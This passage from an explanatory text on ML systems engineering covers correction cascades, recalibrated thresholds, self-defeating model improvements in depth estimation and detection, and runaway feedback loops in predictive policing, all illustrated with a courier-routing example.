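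### Improvements that make the system worse

Sculley and colleagues sum up the difficulty of updating such systems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the courier adds rainfall to a model that already uses recent speeds, retraining also changes the weight on the speeds, because they no longer need to serve as a proxy for rain. The same applies to changes in the training settings or the selection of past cases.

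The courier's arrival times went wrong in this way when the modelling team fixed an error that another team was already correcting. Such a fix can cause more errors when teams build corrections on top of each other. Suppose the model predicts 10 minutes for a road that cars cover in 12. Vans take 14, so the van team trains a small model that adds 4. Electric vans take 15, so another team adds 1 to the van team's figure. Both teams' predictions are right until the modelling team corrects the time for cars to 12. They then rise to 16 and 17, each 2 minutes too high.

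Sculley and colleagues call this a *correction cascade*. It can lead to a deadlock, where improving any part harms the whole. They suggest either giving the original model the information it needs to distinguish the cases, here the type of vehicle, or accepting the extra work of separate models. Undeclared consumers, like the courier's billing department, may have added their own corrections.

Ordinary code can hide faults in the same way. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software choosing Claude's next word sometimes dropped the most probable one, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words, which occasionally returned completely wrong results. The engineers reversed the change and then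 switched to an exact method, which turned out to be much faster than it had once been.

#### A rule that outlives its model

Cloudflare's warning that retraining can shift scores applies to any rule with a fixed threshold, and the effect can be large. Suppose a website blocks every request with a score above 0.9, where the score is supposed to be the probability that the request comes from a bot. The old model scores 2% of requests that high, while a better-calibrated new model scores only 0.5% that high. If the site gets 10 million requests a day, it goes from blocking 200,000 of them to blocking 50,000, although nobody changed the rule.

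Tests of the model alone would not reveal a problem. The new scores may rank the requests in the same order as the old ones, and they are closer to true probabilities. For example, bots might have sent 60% of the requests that the old model scored above 0.9, but 95% of those that the new model scored above 0.9.

| Model | Requests blocked per day | Bots among them | People among them |
|---|---|---|---|
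| Old | 200,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| New | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 |

The site now lets in 72,500 more bots and turns away 77,500 fewer people. If turning away a person is nine times as bad as admitting a bot, 0.9 is the right threshold for calibrated scores, and the site was blocking too much before. If admitting a bot is worse, the threshold has to be lower. To block as much as before, an engineer can look up the score that 2% of recent traffic exceeds, perhaps 0.2. Sculley and colleagues suggest learning thresholds from held-out data, since updating many of them by hand is slow and unreliable. A shadow test would have shown the drop in blocked requests before the release if it had compared those as well as scores.

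#### When retraining does not help

Adjusting the later parts to the new model is the obvious remedy for both the threshold and the correction cascade, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that the system can still end up worse than before. The paper calls a change a *self-defeating improvement* if it makes one model better but makes a second model that uses its output worse, even after the second model is retrained.

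The experiment used a system that might guide a driverless car. A depth model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far away each point is. Detectors then use these distances to find cars and pedestrians. The depth model's direct output is the disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the two images. Depth is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object at 10 metres has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes its estimated distance by about 0.3 metres. At 50 metres the disparity is only 8 pixels, and the same error can change the estimate by 7 metres.

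Wu and colleagues trained one depth model to minimise the error in metres and another to minimise the error in pixels. The second had a lower average error in pixels, 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained detectors for each model. The scores below are average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms.

| Detector | With the first depth model | With the "improved" one |
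|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only within 20 m | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only within 20 m | 44.1 | 46.1 |

To explain such results, Wu and colleagues split the detector's avoidable loss into three parts. Let L be its actual loss, L\* the lowest loss possible with any depth model, L₁ the lowest possible with this depth model, and L₂ the lowest that this type of detector can reach with it. Then

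L − L\* = (L₁ − L\*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂).

The term L₁ − L\* grows when the depth model loses information that the detector needs. This probably happened with cars, because most of them were far away, where the new depth model was less accurate. The term L₂ − L₁ grows when the detector is too simple to use the new output, and L − L₂ grows when the detector has too few training cases.

One of these last two probably explains the result for pedestrians. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate, but the training data also included distant ones, whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model helped.

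The published scores have no error margins, so chance could account for some of the drop of about one point for cars. The drop of nearly seven points for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance. Whether a depth model counts as "improved" also depends on the test, since a test in metres would probably have favoured the first model.

A system can also get worse when one model's errors become too similar to another's. Suppose the courier has two models that detect closed roads, one from GPS traces and one from traffic reports. Each misses 20% of closures, independently of the other, and the planner avoids a road if either model reports it closed. Together they miss 4%. The team then adds the traffic reports to the GPS model's inputs, and that model's miss rate falls to 15%. If the other model also misses all of those closures, the planner misses 15% instead of 4%.

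Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a model's outputs to limit how far an update can change them, or training the later models to tolerate changes, but they don't test either remedy. A classical algorithm can't be retrained for a new input, so the courier would have to change the model, the planner's code or the interface.

### Predictions that change the next training data

A system can also get worse when only the data changes. The planner's routes determine which roads produce GPS traces, and the model later trains on those traces. Sculley and colleagues call this a *direct feedback loop*.

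Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse such a loop in software that tells police where to patrol. Their model has one officer, two regions and an urn of balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in region A and black balls for those in region B. Each day has four steps:

1. The force draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
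2. The officer patrols the region of that colour.
3. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the region's true crime rate.
4. If the officer discovers one, the force adds another ball of that colour, which affects the next day's draw.

The aim is to send each region a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. If the crime rates are 10% in region A and 11% in region B, B should get 52.4% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all of them.

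The reason is that crime in B enters the records more often both because there is more of it and because the officer is there more often. If 60% of the balls are black, the share of black among new balls is

0.6 × 0.11 / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 62.3%.

This is more than 60%, so the share of black balls tends to rise, as it does from any other starting share. If the crime rates are equal, the outcome depends on luck. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share of patrols is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%.

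The researchers then simulated two regions of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. The region with more drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. But when reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, solving the model's equation for these rates still gives the region about 60% of the patrols, which is more than its correct share.

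They correct this by discarding some records. If patrols go to A on 90% of days, the force drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The chance that a day adds a record from A is then 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.009, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099. The ratio is 10 to 11, the same as for the true rates. The force could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from the region with more patrols.

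The correction changes only the input to the prediction software. When Ensign and colleagues applied it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, the predictions fluctuated around the correct shares instead of varying wildly between runs. But discarding records slows learning, and once 99% of patrols go to one region, the force would keep only about 2% of its records. The proof also assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect the true rates. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting is skewed. If it is, the loop remains but the correction may fail.

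The courier's loop preserves predicted times that are too long. Vans avoid a road with such a prediction, so no traces arrive to correct it, as happened after the switch to miles per hour. When the predicted time is too short, vans use the road and their traces correct the error. The firm can break the loop by sending one trip in 50 along a reasonable route chosen at random. If this adds 3 minutes to such a trip, the average across all trips rises by 0.06 minutes. Sculley and colleagues recommend some randomisation of this kind, or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence.

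They also describe *hidden feedback loops*, in which two systems affect each other through the world. If two courier firms predict that a side street will be quiet, both send vans there, and each firm's model learns that the street is slow. Recorded data cannot reveal such a loop before release, because it comes from trips the old system chose. A canary release to 5% of the vans may not reveal it either, since so few vans hardly change the traffic. A firm therefore has to watch travel times at each stage of the release, and wait long enough for the model to retrain on the new routes before adding more vans.
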